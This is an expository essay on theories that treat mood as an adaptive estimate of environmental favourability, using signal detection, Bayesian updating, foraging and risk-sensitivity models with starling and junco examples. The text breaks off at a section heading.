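# Mood as an adaptive estimate of how favourable the environment is

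## What mood is and what it would mean for it to estimate something

Mood is a lasting state, with no single trigger, that shifts how readily an individual responds to possible rewards and threats. Several theories in behavioural ecology, psychology and computational neuroscience treat it as a slowly changing estimate, based on the individual's past rewards, threats and failures, of how worthwhile effort is likely to be.

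Suppose a starling has searched the same fields for a week and found almost nothing to eat. Something then stirs in the grass below its perch, which might be a grub or the wind. Flying down uses energy and exposes the bird to hawks, and the starling stays where it is. A second starling, which has fed well all week in richer fields, sees the same slight movement and flies down at once. Since both birds saw the same thing, the difference in their behaviour comes from something they carried over from the week before. Theories disagree about what this carried-over state tracks, but most allow that the first bird may be behaving sensibly.

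### Mood, emotion and feeling

An emotion is a short-lived response to a particular event or object, such as a starling's alarm when a hawk passes overhead. If the bird is still jumpy an hour later and startles at a falling leaf, that jumpiness is a mood. Moods usually last longer than emotions. Their causes are harder to identify, and they affect how the animal responds to situations unrelated to those causes.

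Researchers have not settled which of these marks matters most. *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* (Rust, 2026) recounts that the 1980 edition of the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis compared emotion to weather and mood to climate, while a psychopathology textbook of the same year used the two words interchangeably. The American Psychological Association still gives "a short-lived emotional state" as one of its two definitions of mood. Having no object does not settle whether a state is a mood either. *Affect Without Object* (Price, 2006) describes a woman who wakes at night in a panic about nothing she can name. Price counts this as an emotion because panic brings an urge to flee, whereas an apprehensive mood leaves a person on the lookout and ready to flee, but without the urge.

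Carry-over is the more useful criterion here, since a summary of past experience has to outlast the experience. Nettle and Bateson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood and Its Disorders*, make it a necessary condition for mood. Someone who has just had a bad fright is having an emotion, which counts as a mood only once it affects their later activities. Price's main example also involves carry-over. Annie comes home from work irritable, and when a colleague telephones with a question, she snaps at him and slams the phone down, though the same call might not have bothered her on another evening.

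Trimmer, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States*, distinguish moods as free-floating conscious feelings from moods as dispositions to judge things favourably or unfavourably, which show up most when information is poor. Evolutionary theories use the second sense, so the same model can cover starlings and people while leaving open what a starling feels, if it feels anything. Rust reports a proposal to use "temporally extended affective state" for animals and keep "mood" for what humans consciously experience, but the choice of term does not affect what follows.

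Nettle and Bateson describe the disposition with two independent settings, one for readiness to respond to possible reward and the other for possible punishment. Low mood is a reluctance to respond to possible reward, while anxious mood is a readiness to respond to even slight signs of threat. An individual can be in either state, both or neither.

### Thresholds and priors

These settings are detection thresholds, meaning how much evidence an individual needs before it responds to a possible reward or threat. The starling on its perch faces a detection problem with four possible outcomes. Flying down is a true positive if it finds a grub and a false positive if it finds only grass. Staying put is a false negative if the grub was there and a true negative if it wasn't. The signal is too faint for the bird to avoid both kinds of error. With a lower threshold, it catches more grubs but makes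 more wasted flights.

The best threshold depends on how common grubs are and on what each outcome is worth. In the formula that Nettle and Bateson take from signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding on noisy evidence, the bird should respond when

λ > [(1 − p) / p] × [(gain from a true negative + cost of a false positive) / (gain from a true positive + cost of a false negative)]

Here p is the probability that a grub is there, before the bird takes the movement into account, and λ is the probability of the movement with a grub divided by its probability without one. Suppose the payoffs balance, so that the second fraction equals 1, and the movement is three times as likely with a grub (λ = 3). In the rich fields, where p is 1/2, the threshold is 1, and the bird should go because 3 is above it. In the poor fields, where p is 1/10, the threshold rises to 9, so the bird should stay.

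The probability p is a prior, the probability assigned to a state of the world before the next piece of evidence arrives. Bayesian updating revises it by multiplying the prior odds by λ. For the well-fed starling, odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, a 75% chance of a grub. For the unlucky one, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, or 25%. Both birds have updated correctly, but their pasts gave them different priors. If the sign were much clearer, say λ = 100, the unlucky bird would reach about 92% and would fly down too. Differences in prior matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, which is why experimenters measure an animal's mood by showing it ambiguous signals.

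Payoffs can move the threshold just as far. Failing to flee from a hawk may kill the bird, while fleeing needlessly uses a few calories. If that makes the second fraction 1/20, and hawks are about one time in ten, the threshold for fleeing falls from 9 to 0.45. The bird should then flee even from a rustle that is twice as common without a hawk as with one. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle: when misses are disastrous, most of the alarms from a well-set detector are false. Trimmer and colleagues point to a human parallel. People with a fear of spiders have a lower threshold for detecting them, so they more often mistake other images for spiders, but they are no more accurate overall.

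Hunger complicates the opening case for the same reason. A starving bird gains more from a grub, which lowers its threshold, but a bad week also lowers p, which raises the threshold. The bird may also have less energy to waste on a flight that finds no food. Theories of mood disagree about which effect is stronger, and the formula alone does not settle it.

### Learning from a bad week

The starling has to get its prior from somewhere. One simple way is to keep a running estimate and correct it after each outcome. The correction starts from the prediction error, which Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, place at the centre of their account of mood: the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate is the fraction of that error by which the estimate changes:

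new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate)

Suppose a starling expects ten grubs a day and finds none. The prediction error is −10, so with a learning rate of 0.1 its estimate drops to 9. After seven empty days the estimate is about 4.8, whereas with a learning rate of 0.5 it would be below 0.1. If the starling then finds ten grubs on the eighth day, the estimate rises to about 5.3 at the lower rate and about 5 at the higher rate. That one good day reverses half of the earlier fall at the higher rate but only a tenth of it at the lower rate.

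A running quantity like this is a favourability estimate. It summarises past evidence about how well effort is likely to be rewarded in the present environment. Whether a fast or slow estimate serves the bird better depends on autocorrelation, the degree to which conditions now predict conditions later. Last week's failures help the bird predict what is coming if one poor week usually follows another, but not if each day's conditions are independent of the last.

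### Resetting and carrying over

Nettle and Bateson ask what an animal would lose if it had emotions but no moods. An animal with this design, which they call a fixed-emotion architecture, would feel full alarm when a hawk appeared and respond to food when it found some, but its thresholds would return to the same values after each episode. In an animal with mood, some of the change in thresholds carries over into the next episode.

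The resetting animal's fixed thresholds could be exactly right for the long-run average of its world. If each day were independent of the last, it would do better than the animal with moods, which would stay on its perch after an unlucky week even though the odds had not changed. Resetting is a handicap when good and bad conditions come in runs, because the animal starts every day, good or bad, with average expectations. At the other extreme, if conditions never changed, an individual could set its thresholds once and keep them for life. Nettle and Bateson conclude that mood is most useful at intermediate autocorrelation, where the recent past is informative but goes out of date.

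An animal's own condition also persists. A bird that is lame today will probably be lame tomorrow, and lameness makes failing to notice a hawk more dangerous. So carry-over could be useful even when past surroundings don't help predict future ones.

Moods also affect more areas of life than this argument can easily explain. Giving captive birds cover to hide in changes how they respond to signs of toxins in their prey, yet Nettle and Bateson see no reason why the number of predators nearby should predict how toxic insects are. If autocorrelation were the only consideration, we would expect a separate mood for each area of life. They tentatively suggest that moods are this broad because an animal's physical condition affects its ability to cope with everything.

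### An estimate or only an effect

Many effects of a bad week persist without estimating anything. After seven days of flying without finding food, the starling may have sore wing muscles, and soreness would also keep it on its perch. To count as an estimate, a state should vary with the evidence, guide action in the way that evidence warrants, and be capable of being wrong. Sore muscles fail the second condition. They discourage the bird from flying to an obvious feast as much as to a flicker in the grass, and they don't ease when it sees a flock feeding in the next field. An estimate of favourability should hold the bird back mainly from doubtful prospects, and should change when the bird gets good news.

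Price makes the third condition more concrete. On Price's account, a mood such as irritability has the job of preparing a person for surroundings in which offence is more likely than usual. It can carry the information that offence is more likely if it follows a string of provocations. It can also come from too much coffee, in which case it is an illusion. Price accepts that moods might be illusory most of the time, provided that they have sometimes done their job in the past. By this generous standard, showing that mood is an estimate would leave open whether it is a good one.

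*What's Low Mood All About?* (Turner, 2025) argues that low mood has a more specific content, representing good events as less likely on average than bad ones and also carrying an instruction to limit the use of resources. The argument rests on how low mood affects judgement. *Low Mood* (Turner, 2023) reviews experiments in which researchers lowered people's mood with sad films, music or memories and then asked them how likely various events were. They judged making new friends less likely, and being mugged more likely, than people in a neutral or better mood did. The shift extended to events outside their own lives, such as the assassination of an American president or the discovery of a cure for cancer.

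In these results, mood changed expectations about unrelated things, as a general estimate would. But a sad film is no evidence about muggings, so something other than evidence moved the estimate. Mood might still be an estimate, just as a thermometer held over a kettle is still a thermometer even though it gives the wrong temperature for the room. For that to be true, the things that lower mood in ordinary life must tend to go with poor prospects, which has to be shown by something other than a laboratory film.

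Other philosophers deny that moods represent anything. *The puzzle of mood rationality*, by Bradley (2024), describes the orthodox position that moods are mere causal influences on thought and give a person no reason to think or act differently. *A Theory of Moods and Their Place in Our Science of Mind* presents a theory without representation, in which moods are biases in processes such as memory and attention, and affect thoughts regardless of what the thoughts are about. The biological theories could survive this objection, because a bias in attention that grew with each failure and shrank with each success could serve as a prior whether or not it represented anything. The greater threat to them is empirical, since mood would fail the first condition if it mostly rose and fell regardless of what had happened to the individual.

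### Low mood and depression

Low mood, as a raised threshold for pursuing rewards, differs from clinical depression, though their symptoms overlap heavily and include fatigue, pessimism and loss of pleasure. Turner (2024), in *Bad Feelings, Best Explanations*, says that depression requires many symptoms at once, for more than two weeks, with serious disruption of ordinary life. Turner regards this as a difference of degree. Nettle and Bateson likewise find no natural gap in the population between the unhappy and the ill, and they call the two-week cutoff arbitrary.

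Even if low mood is useful, depression may not be. Natural selection can favour a capacity that does a lot of harm in particular cases, as the smoke detector principle implies. A useful mechanism can also break down, and Eldar and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A bad mood makes outcomes seem worse than they are, the apparent disappointments lower mood further, and the cycle continues until expectations fall to match how outcomes seem.

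Turner's thesis defends the much stronger claim that in most cases of depression the low mood system is working properly. Nettle and Bateson, more cautiously, think it likely that current diagnoses mix people whose mood is responding normally to bad circumstances with people in whom the mechanism has gone wrong. They note that outsiders seldom know enough about a person's life to tell the two apart. Doctors can treat low mood without settling this, just as they relieve pain without first asking whether the patient's pain system is faulty.

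### Five views of what mood tracks

One view holds that mood estimates how much reward and danger the surroundings contain. Another holds that it estimates the individual's own reserves of energy, health, wealth or support, and therefore how much risk the individual can safely take. A view centred on goals holds that low mood reflects poor prospects for something the individual is pursuing, and makes the individual readier to give up. On the momentum view, which Eldar and colleagues defend, mood follows the direction and speed at which rewards are changing, so it could rise during a spring when rewards are scarce but increasing. The remaining view is that mood largely follows an endogenous rhythm, a regular change that the body generates and that persists without outside cues. If so, much of the rise and fall in mood would be unrelated to recent events.

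## The view that mood estimates how rich and how dangerous the surroundings are

If mood is an estimate of the surroundings, a starling that has hunted all week without finding food is in a low mood because it estimates that little in its fields is worth flying down for. A week of narrow escapes from hawks would teach it that the fields are dangerous and leave it anxious. Nettle and Bateson make the strongest case for this view, because they work out how much a bad day should change behaviour and in which environments it should have no effect.

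### Two axes for mood

Nettle and Bateson plot moods on a plane whose axes are the two detection thresholds. Depressed mood, their term for low mood whether or not the animal is ill, is on the left, where animals pursue a reward only on strong evidence. Anxious mood is at the bottom, where weak evidence of a threat is enough to alarm them. Positive mood is at the upper right, where animals readily pursue rewards and are not easily alarmed.

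A single scale from bad to good would lose information, though it would be simpler. A field can be full of both grubs and hawks, and the starling should then act on faint signs of either. Evidence from humans also supports two axes. Nettle and Bateson cite research in which depression typically followed losses and humiliations, while anxiety typically followed dangers.

The symptoms of depressed mood fit a raised threshold fairly well. People in this state expect to fail, expect little pleasure if they succeed, and feel too tired to try. For the starling, these correspond to a low chance of reward, a small reward and a lot of effort, any of which would be a reason to leave a doubtful reward alone. But this is only weak evidence that mood tracks the surroundings, because an animal short of energy should also be reluctant to try, even where food is plentiful.

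### How yesterday should change today's threshold

The formula for the best threshold comes from comparing two courses of action. Suppose the starling hears a rustle that might be a hawk. Before the rustle, the odds of a hawk were p to (1 − p), and the rustle multiplies them by λ. If a hawk is there, a bird that flees gains the benefit of a true positive and escapes the cost of a false negative. If there is no hawk, it pays the cost of a false positive and gives up the benefit of a true negative. Fleeing is the better choice when

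λ × p × (gain from a true positive + cost of a false negative) > (1 − p) × (gain from a true negative + cost of a false positive)

Dividing through to leave λ on its own gives the threshold formula, which reduces to (1 − p)/p when the payoffs balance.

Nettle and Bateson then let p depend on the day before:

p today = m + b × (p yesterday − m)

Here m is the long-run average prevalence of threats, and b is the autocorrelation, the share of yesterday's departure from the average that carries over to today. Suppose m is 0.5 and b is 0.5. After a dangerous day, when the prevalence was 0.9, the starling should expect 0.7 today, so its threshold should be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. After a safe day at 0.1 it should expect 0.3, which puts the threshold at 2.33. The same calculation for other values of b gives:

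| Autocorrelation (b) | Threshold after a dangerous day (0.9) | Threshold after a safe day (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 9 |

A rustle has a λ of 2 if it is twice as likely when a hawk is present as when one is absent. When b is 0.5, the starling should flee from this rustle after a dangerous day but ignore it after a safe one. When b is 0, it should flee after either kind of day.

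The model also implies that an anxious mood should wear off. If the starling learns nothing more after its dangerous day, the prevalence it should expect falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and then to 0.55, and its threshold climbs from 0.43 to 0.67 and then to 0.82. A change that outlasts its cause but gradually fades is roughly what people mean by a mood.

In the table, yesterday has its largest effect when b is 1. Nettle and Bateson, however, expect mood to help most at intermediate autocorrelation, because an animal has no need to revise its estimate in a world that never changes. Their argument goes beyond the formula, which gives the best threshold for each day but not how much better a bird with moods would do than a bird without them.

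People seem to expect conditions to persist, sometimes too readily. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues discuss the "hot hand" belief that a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score with the next shot. In the data they cite, each shot was independent of the last. They suggest that the error comes from a general rule adapted to a world where resources usually come in clumps.

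### Learning how rich a habitat is

In the threshold model, the animal knows how common threats were yesterday, but a real starling knows only about those it happened to meet. Ecologists had already studied the equivalent problem for food. In 1976 Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, which applies to an animal that feeds in patches and gradually depletes them. The animal should leave a patch when its rate of intake there falls to the average for the habitat, counting the time spent travelling between patches.

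Suppose a starling feeds in a patch that yields 8 grubs in the first minute, then 6, 4, 2 and 1, and the next patch is four minutes away. The bird does best by staying three minutes, which gives it 18 grubs for every seven minutes of feeding and flying, or about 2.6 a minute. It should stay for the third minute because 4 grubs is above that average, and then leave because a fourth minute would add only 2. If the patches are ten minutes apart, the best achievable average drops to about 1.4 a minute, so the fourth minute is worth staying for too.

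This average is the average reward rate, the reward an individual gains per unit of time across everything it does. A low estimate of it does not simply mean low effort. In a poor habitat, the starling should be slower to chase a possible grub, because there probably isn't one, but more persistent at a patch it has already found, because there is little better elsewhere.

Charnov's theorem leaves open how the forager could know the average. John McNamara and Alasdair Houston later proposed a simple learning rule, which Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, used in simulations. The forager keeps an estimate of how long it takes to find one unit of food, and revises it after each patch:

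new estimate = (1 − g) × old estimate + g × (time per unit of food in the last patch, including the journey)

The weight g is a learning rate, as in the running estimate of grubs per day. If a starling expects a grub every 4 minutes but took 20 minutes to find 2 in its last patch, then with g at 0.25 its estimate rises to 5.5 minutes per grub. It leaves a patch when it has waited longer than its estimate, so one bad patch makes it wait longer at the next before giving up.

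Eliassen and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated foragers of each type through a season of 4,000 time steps. They compared learners with foragers that had the best possible fixed waiting time, and with others that were given the right waiting time for each moment without having to learn it. When food became more plentiful over the season, learners could beat the fixed foragers and come close to the informed ones. When the average stayed constant, learning had no value, because an inborn rule could already be right. Learning didn't help when food was declining either, because learners do much of their sampling early, when feeding was best.

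Luck mattered too. When food came in large, rare items, even foragers that judged a patch by what they had caught there did worse than foragers that ignored their catches and left after a set time. The paper gives the example of an arctic fox. A starved reindeer is a big meal, but finding one is close to random, so the fox learns little from it about where to look next. On a cliff of nesting birds, success is frequent and varies more systematically, so the fox can learn from it.

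Unlike the threshold model, these simulations measure the benefit of carrying information over, and they support Nettle and Bateson's claim that this benefit depends on change. They also narrow the claim, because learners had an advantage when conditions persistently improved but not when they persistently declined. The foragers were learning only about food, so their estimate would not have made them quicker to react to possible threats.

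### Deciding quickly or carefully

A threshold determines whether an animal acts, but speed also matters, because a starling that correctly identifies a hawk can still die if it does so too late. Trimmer and colleagues include speed in a model where an animal meets another that is either predator or prey, and has to approach or withdraw before it can be sure which.

They use the drift diffusion model, a standard account of choices between two options. The animal keeps a running total of noisy evidence as it arrives. The total tends to drift upwards if the stranger is prey and downwards if it is a predator. The animal approaches when the total reaches an upper boundary and flees when it reaches a lower one. Setting the boundaries further from the starting point makes decisions slower but reduces mistakes.

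In the model, approaching a predator is always fatal. An animal that flees survives with probability e^(−θT), where T is the time it took to decide and θ is the predator's speed. If it takes two units of time to decide, it has an 82% chance of surviving a slow predator (θ = 0.1) but a 14% chance of surviving a fast one (θ = 1). Prey lose value in the same way the longer the animal takes to decide, because they escape.

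Trimmer and colleagues calculated which boundaries bring the highest expected payoff. These depend on the prior probability of a predator, which the animal estimates from cues it had before the stranger appeared. As this probability rises, the boundary for fleeing moves closer, until the animal should flee without waiting for any evidence. It should also approach without waiting if predators are very unlikely. When the other animals around are slow, it has time to look for longer, so its prior makes less difference.

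The two boundaries can also describe mood in terms of two dispositions. One is expectation, or whether the next encounter is likely to go well or badly, which shifts the balance between approaching and fleeing. The other is preparedness, or how little evidence the animal needs before doing either. These dispositions resemble valence and arousal, the two dimensions on which many psychologists chart human feelings. They are Nettle and Bateson's axes rotated by 45 degrees.

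In the model, the best decision depends on five things: the risk of a predator, the speed of predators, the speed of prey, the size of prey and the value of the animal's own life. Two numbers can summarise everything the animal needs to know about all five, so a mood could guide behaviour well without representing the details of the surroundings. This result follows from using a drift diffusion model, which has only two boundaries to set. Trimmer and colleagues accept that two numbers would be too few for a problem that didn't reduce to two boundaries, and say it is unclear how to add even a third option, such as ignoring the stranger. They also don't claim that the brain represents emotions this way.

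### Why empty fields should make a bird warier of hawks

This view has the most difficulty explaining why a mood caused by one thing changes how an animal responds to others. A week without grubs is good evidence that grubs are scarce, so it should make the starling slower to fly down for them, but it is much less obvious why it should also make the bird flinch at shadows. The captive birds that judged toxic prey differently once they had cover pose the same problem.

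Nettle and Bateson's tentative answer is that an animal's physical condition affects everything it does, which the formula can represent. A weak starling is slower to escape, so overlooking a hawk is more dangerous for it. Suppose that hawks are present half the time and that every payoff in the formula equals 1, which puts the threshold for fleeing at 2/2, or 1. If a hungry week raises the harm from missing a hawk to 1.4, the threshold drops to 2/2.4, or 0.83, even though the bird has learned nothing new about hawks. Weakness also makes wasted flights more harmful, which raises the threshold for chasing food. Nettle and Bateson think this could be why depression and anxiety so often occur together in people, even though the two thresholds are separate.

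Starlings without water to bathe in became more sensitive to another starling's alarm call, presumably because their flight feathers were in worse condition and they could not escape as well. A lack of bathing water is not evidence about predators, so we would not expect this if mood estimated only the surroundings.

The answer is flawed as a defence of the view because it explains the spread of mood by changing the payoffs while leaving the estimate of danger unchanged. To that extent, the bird's wariness reflects its own condition rather than its surroundings. The explanation also doesn't fit the captive birds especially well, since cover changes where a bird can hide without obviously changing how strong it is.

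The direction of the effect is uncertain too. In Trimmer and colleagues' model, an animal in poor condition has less future to lose and should be readier to approach a stranger, which they describe as a more positive mood. They note that fleeing a predator could make the world seem more dangerous, which would make the animal less willing to take risks, but could also leave it hungrier, which would make it more willing. Physical condition therefore ensures that an animal's experience of one danger or reward affects its response to others, but a run of bad experiences need not make it more fearful.

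In *When Is General Wariness Favored in Avoiding Multiple Predator Types?*, Brilot, Bateson, Nettle and colleagues (2012) offer a different reason for wariness to spread. Their model bird faces cats and hawks. It can keep feeding, fly into a tall tree to avoid a cat, or dive into dense cover to avoid a hawk. The penalty is 10 for missing either predator and 1 for evading it or for a false alarm. The researchers ask when a greater risk of cats should make the bird quicker to dive away from a possible hawk.

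Suppose the bird has noticed something, and now puts the chance of a hawk at 8%, of a cat at 9% and of neither at 83%. Diving into dense cover saves 9 if there is a hawk, an expected benefit of 0.72, and loses 1 if there is nothing, an expected loss of 0.83. If cover is useless against cats, the chance of a cat doesn't affect the choice, and the bird should keep feeding. Now suppose that cover halves the damage a cat would do, saving 5. That adds 0.45 to the expected benefit, bringing it to 1.17, and the bird should dive. The risk of cats has made the bird warier of hawks because diving into cover helps against both.

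The authors expected wariness to spread when predators were hard to tell apart, but found that this difficulty made no difference when the predators were equally dangerous. If the responses to the two predators have nothing in common, a bird that is unsure which one it faces should still respond to the more likely predator and ignore the other.

Few experiments test this directly, but most of those Brilot and colleagues found are consistent with it. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards and eagles, which require incompatible escapes. When researchers repeated one call until the monkeys stopped reacting, the monkeys still reacted to the other call. Crimson rosellas, a species of parrot, changed how watchful they were after hearing birds of prey, but did not flee any sooner from an approaching human. Chaffinches mobbed a stuffed dog more vigorously if they had already seen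 a stuffed owl. Fathead minnows fit the model less well, because they extend a learned fear to fish that resemble the original predator, regardless of how dangerous those fish are. Brilot and colleagues reply that similar predators usually call for the same defence, so resemblance is a reasonable guide.

Shared responses explain how fear of one predator could become fear of another. They explain less about the starling, since diving into a bush doesn't relieve hunger, but they may still account for some of its apparent wariness. Staying on the perch saves energy when food is scarce and is also safer if there are hawks about, so a bird that expects few grubs will look cautious even if it expects no more hawks than before. It would be better to test whether hunger changes the bird's reaction to an alarm call, since there is then no food to give up on.

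The view could still hold if scarce food and danger tend to occur together. If hard winters both empty the fields and make hawks hungrier, for example, then empty fields are evidence that hawks are a greater threat, and a single estimate of how bad things are would be useful. Food and danger might be more closely linked than predators and toxic insects are, but someone would need to measure this in the places where the animals evolved, and the link would vary from species to species.

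### Whether mood is one thing

If moods spread for several different reasons, the simplest conclusion might be that no single thing is spreading. Evans argues along these lines in a 1999 conference paper, *From moods to modules*, starting from the claim in evolutionary psychology that the mind consists of many special-purpose mechanisms, or modules, each shaped by natural selection to solve a particular problem. Fear could plausibly depend on one such module, for avoiding predators. Moods look quite different, because many small events bring them on and they affect memory and judgement across many areas of life.

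Evans turns to evolutionary theories of depression to see what might produce moods. One attributes depression to a mechanism for comparing oneself with rivals, another attributes depression after childbirth to a mechanism for judging whether the baby will survive, and a third attributes depression to failures in exchanging favours. None explains why bad weather or isolation lowers mood, and none covers anxiety or irritability. Evans infers that each mood probably draws on many mechanisms and on information they share. If so, psychologists might do better to drop the concept of mood.

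The list of causes is better supported than the inference drawn from it. Varied causes do not show that there are many mechanisms, because many kinds of event can affect a single estimate. Evans also concedes that the evidence was thin and the conclusion partly a guess. Nettle and Bateson do not need to settle how many mechanisms there are, because they define mood by what happens to the thresholds. If a bad week raises the starling's threshold for pursuing rewards, that counts as low mood however many mechanisms produced it.

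But their plane does assume that an animal has one threshold for rewards in general and one for threats in general. The vervets seem to have at least two for threats. If a starling could be pessimistic about grubs and hopeful about mates in the same week, a single point on the plane would be an average that matched neither state. A compromise would be to treat moods as Nesse treats emotions in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, as patterns of response that evolved from one another and have only partly separated. A bad week for food should then affect wariness somewhat, but less than a week with many hawks around. This seems the most likely version of the view, although it gives up the idea that mood is a single estimate of how good the surroundings are.

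The psychologist William Morris had proposed that people learn from their emotions how things are going around them, and from their moods whether their own resources are adequate. Evans objects that surroundings and resources are hard to separate. Someone who is miserable from hunger is short of energy and also has no food within reach, and the misery depends on both. An empty field is likewise much worse for a starling that has already used up its fat.

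## The view that mood reflects the individual's own reserves

A starling that has used up its fat could sensibly avoid risks, because it has no energy to spare for another wasted flight, or take them in the hope of a large meal, because it will die if it carries on as before. *An evolutionary model of low mood states* (Nettle, 2008) starts from this puzzle. Other theorists had explained the pessimism, fatigue and loss of pleasure in low mood as ways of stopping an individual from taking risks when it is in a weak position. Nettle points out that low mood would have been just as easy to explain if it had made people energetic and daring.

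Some evidence favours the opposite explanation. Severe hunger makes animals more active and more willing to leave cover when predators are near, and it makes people restless and impulsive rather than listless. If mood tracks reserves, a theory of mood has to explain when low reserves favour caution and when they favour taking risks.

### When a hungry bird should gamble

Behavioural ecologists had already studied this problem for food. They use "risk" to mean variability in what an option yields, rather than danger. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes an experiment in which Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds, a choice between two feeding stations. One always gave four millet seeds, and the other gave either one or seven with equal probability, so both averaged four. The juncos preferred the constant station at 19°C and the variable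 one at 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm.

Stephens had explained in 1981 why this could make sense. A small bird in winter has to build up enough energy by dusk to survive the night. According to his energy budget rule, it should choose the more variable option when

current reserves + (average rate of gain × time left) < reserves needed at dusk

and the steadier option when the left side is larger.

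Suppose a junco has time for ten more visits and needs 50 more seeds. The constant station will give it 40, so it will certainly die if it feeds there. At the variable station it needs at least seven lucky visits out of ten, which gives it a 17% chance of surviving. If it needs only 35 seeds, the constant station guarantees survival, while the variable one leaves it a 38% chance of dying. The bird should therefore choose the variable station in the first case and the constant one in the second, even though both have the same average yield.

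In Stephens's model, the bird had to choose one option and keep to it. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, explain that the rule still holds if the bird can choose again after each visit, basing each choice on its current reserves and the time it has left.

### Nettle's model

Nettle extended this reasoning from starvation to any kind of reserves. In his model, an individual has a state S, which could represent its health, wealth or social position. Falling below a threshold R is dangerous, though not necessarily fatal. At each step, the individual uses up an amount c of its reserves and chooses an action. The actions all have the same average payoff, μ, but the standard deviation of the payoff, σ, differs between them.

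The individual's first aim is to make its chance of ending the step below R as small as possible. If it can get that chance down to 1% or less, its aim becomes the largest possible gain. When payoffs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance of ending above the line is

Φ[(S + μ − R − c) / σ]

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. The top of the fraction is the margin by which an average outcome would clear the danger line. If the margin is positive, a larger spread makes the fraction smaller and so reduces the chance of staying safe. If the margin is negative, an average outcome isn't good enough, and a larger spread improves the individual's chances.

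In Nettle's example R is 6, μ is 3, c is 1, and the available spreads run from 1 to 10. The margin is then S − 4. For the chance of safety to reach 99%, the margin has to be at least 2.33 times the spread, so the largest acceptable spread is (S − 4)/2.33. This gives the following results for four individuals:

| State (S) | Chance of ending above 6 with a spread of 1 | Chance of ending above 6 with a spread of 10 | Best spread |
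|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 46% | 10 |
| 5 | 84% | 54% | 1 |
| 8 | over 99% | 66% | 1.7 |
| 10 | over 99% | 73% | 2.6 |

Below a state of 4, the individual should take the biggest gamble it can. From 4 to about 6.3, it should take the smallest, because even that leaves more than a 1% chance of ending in danger. Above 6.3, the best size of gamble increases gradually as the individual's state improves. The switch to the biggest gamble comes at 4, below the danger line, because an average action brings a net gain of 2. An individual at 5 is already in danger but can expect to reach 7 by taking the smallest gamble.

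Nettle matches the cautious middle zone to ordinary low mood, and good states to high mood, with its optimism and appetite for new projects. For dire states, Nettle suggests agitated depression or dysphoric mania. Patients with agitated depression feel wretched but are restless, with racing thoughts and risky impulses. Dysphoric mania combines the energy of mania with sadness, anxiety or anger. On Nettle and Bateson's plane of moods, someone in either condition would be at the lower right, quick to pursue rewards and to take alarm.

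If this is correct, a single scale from bad to good mood cannot predict how much risk someone will take, because a person whose reserves keep falling should become steadily more cautious and then, at some point, suddenly reckless.

The clinical evidence for this last step is weak. Psychiatrists have published many reports of mania after terrible events, including "funeral mania" after the death of a close relative. But case reports can't show that mania is more common after such events than at other times. Nettle cites a 2005 review which concluded that the best studies, those comparing life events before and after manic episodes in the same people, found no such link. Nettle replies that these studies did not separate dysphoric mania from euphoric mania, the kind predicted to follow success. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves the prediction without support. Hagen (2011), in *Evolutionary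 Theories of Depression*, similarly complains that researchers across the field have tested few of the theories' new predictions.

### How much the model assumes

Nettle's model partly assumes the boldness of high mood instead of explaining it. All the actions have the same average payoff, so an individual that cared only about its average gain would have no reason to prefer a larger spread of payoffs once it was safe. The individual in the model prefers one because Nettle stipulates that it then wants the largest possible gain. He acknowledges that the gradual rise in risk-taking in good states comes from this stipulation.

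The 1% cut-off is also arbitrary, but less depends on it. With a cut-off of 5%, the cautious zone would run from 4 to about 5.6, and the three zones would stay in the same order. The switch to gambling in dire states requires only a line that the individual badly needs to be above, so it does not depend on the cut-off.

Nettle's better reply is that McNamara and colleagues found a somewhat similar pattern in 1991 from different assumptions. The animal in their model had to avoid starving, but it could also reproduce if its reserves reached a second, higher threshold. It gambled when its reserves were very low, played safe when they were moderate, and took some risks again when they were higher. Well-off animals had a reason to take risks because they could gain enough to reproduce.

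Houston and Rosenström illustrate how two thresholds can favour a moderate gamble. Suppose surviving the night is worth 5 to an animal, and surviving with enough energy to reproduce is worth 7. A steady option that guarantees survival but never allows reproduction is worth 5. A moderately variable option that guarantees survival and allows reproduction half the time is worth 6. A highly variable option that allows reproduction half the time but otherwise leads to starvation is worth only 3.5. This could explain why rufous hummingbirds prefer flowers of intermediate variability. But an animal that can already expect to pass the second threshold has nothing more to gain, so it should avoid risk again. In Nettle's model, by contrast, the best spread of outcomes keeps increasing as the animal's state improves, until it reaches the largest spread available. High mood in very well-off individuals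 would therefore make sense only if they had some further goal to reach.

Another problem with Nettle's model is that the individual cannot choose to do nothing. Every action uses the same amount of resources and brings the same average return, so the model explains why someone in a poor state would choose a safe activity over a risky one. Low mood also makes people less active overall, and fatigue would explain this only if riskier activities were usually more tiring too.

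Natural selection may also discourage individuals in dire states from gambling. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated a choice between a constant payoff of 1.8 and a variable payoff of 0.2 or 3.8, which averages 2. A family line's growth multiplies across generations, so if every gambler has good luck in one generation and bad luck in the next, the line shrinks to 0.76 times its original size (3.8 × 0.2), while a cautious line grows to 3.24 times its size (1.8 × 1.8). Selection can therefore favour caution even where a gamble would improve the individual's own prospects. The effect weakens when relatives have independent luck and when each individual makes many such choices in a lifetime. Desperate gambling is therefore more likely to evolve for daily foraging than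 for rare decisions whose outcomes depend on weather that affects everyone.

### Do hungry animals gamble?

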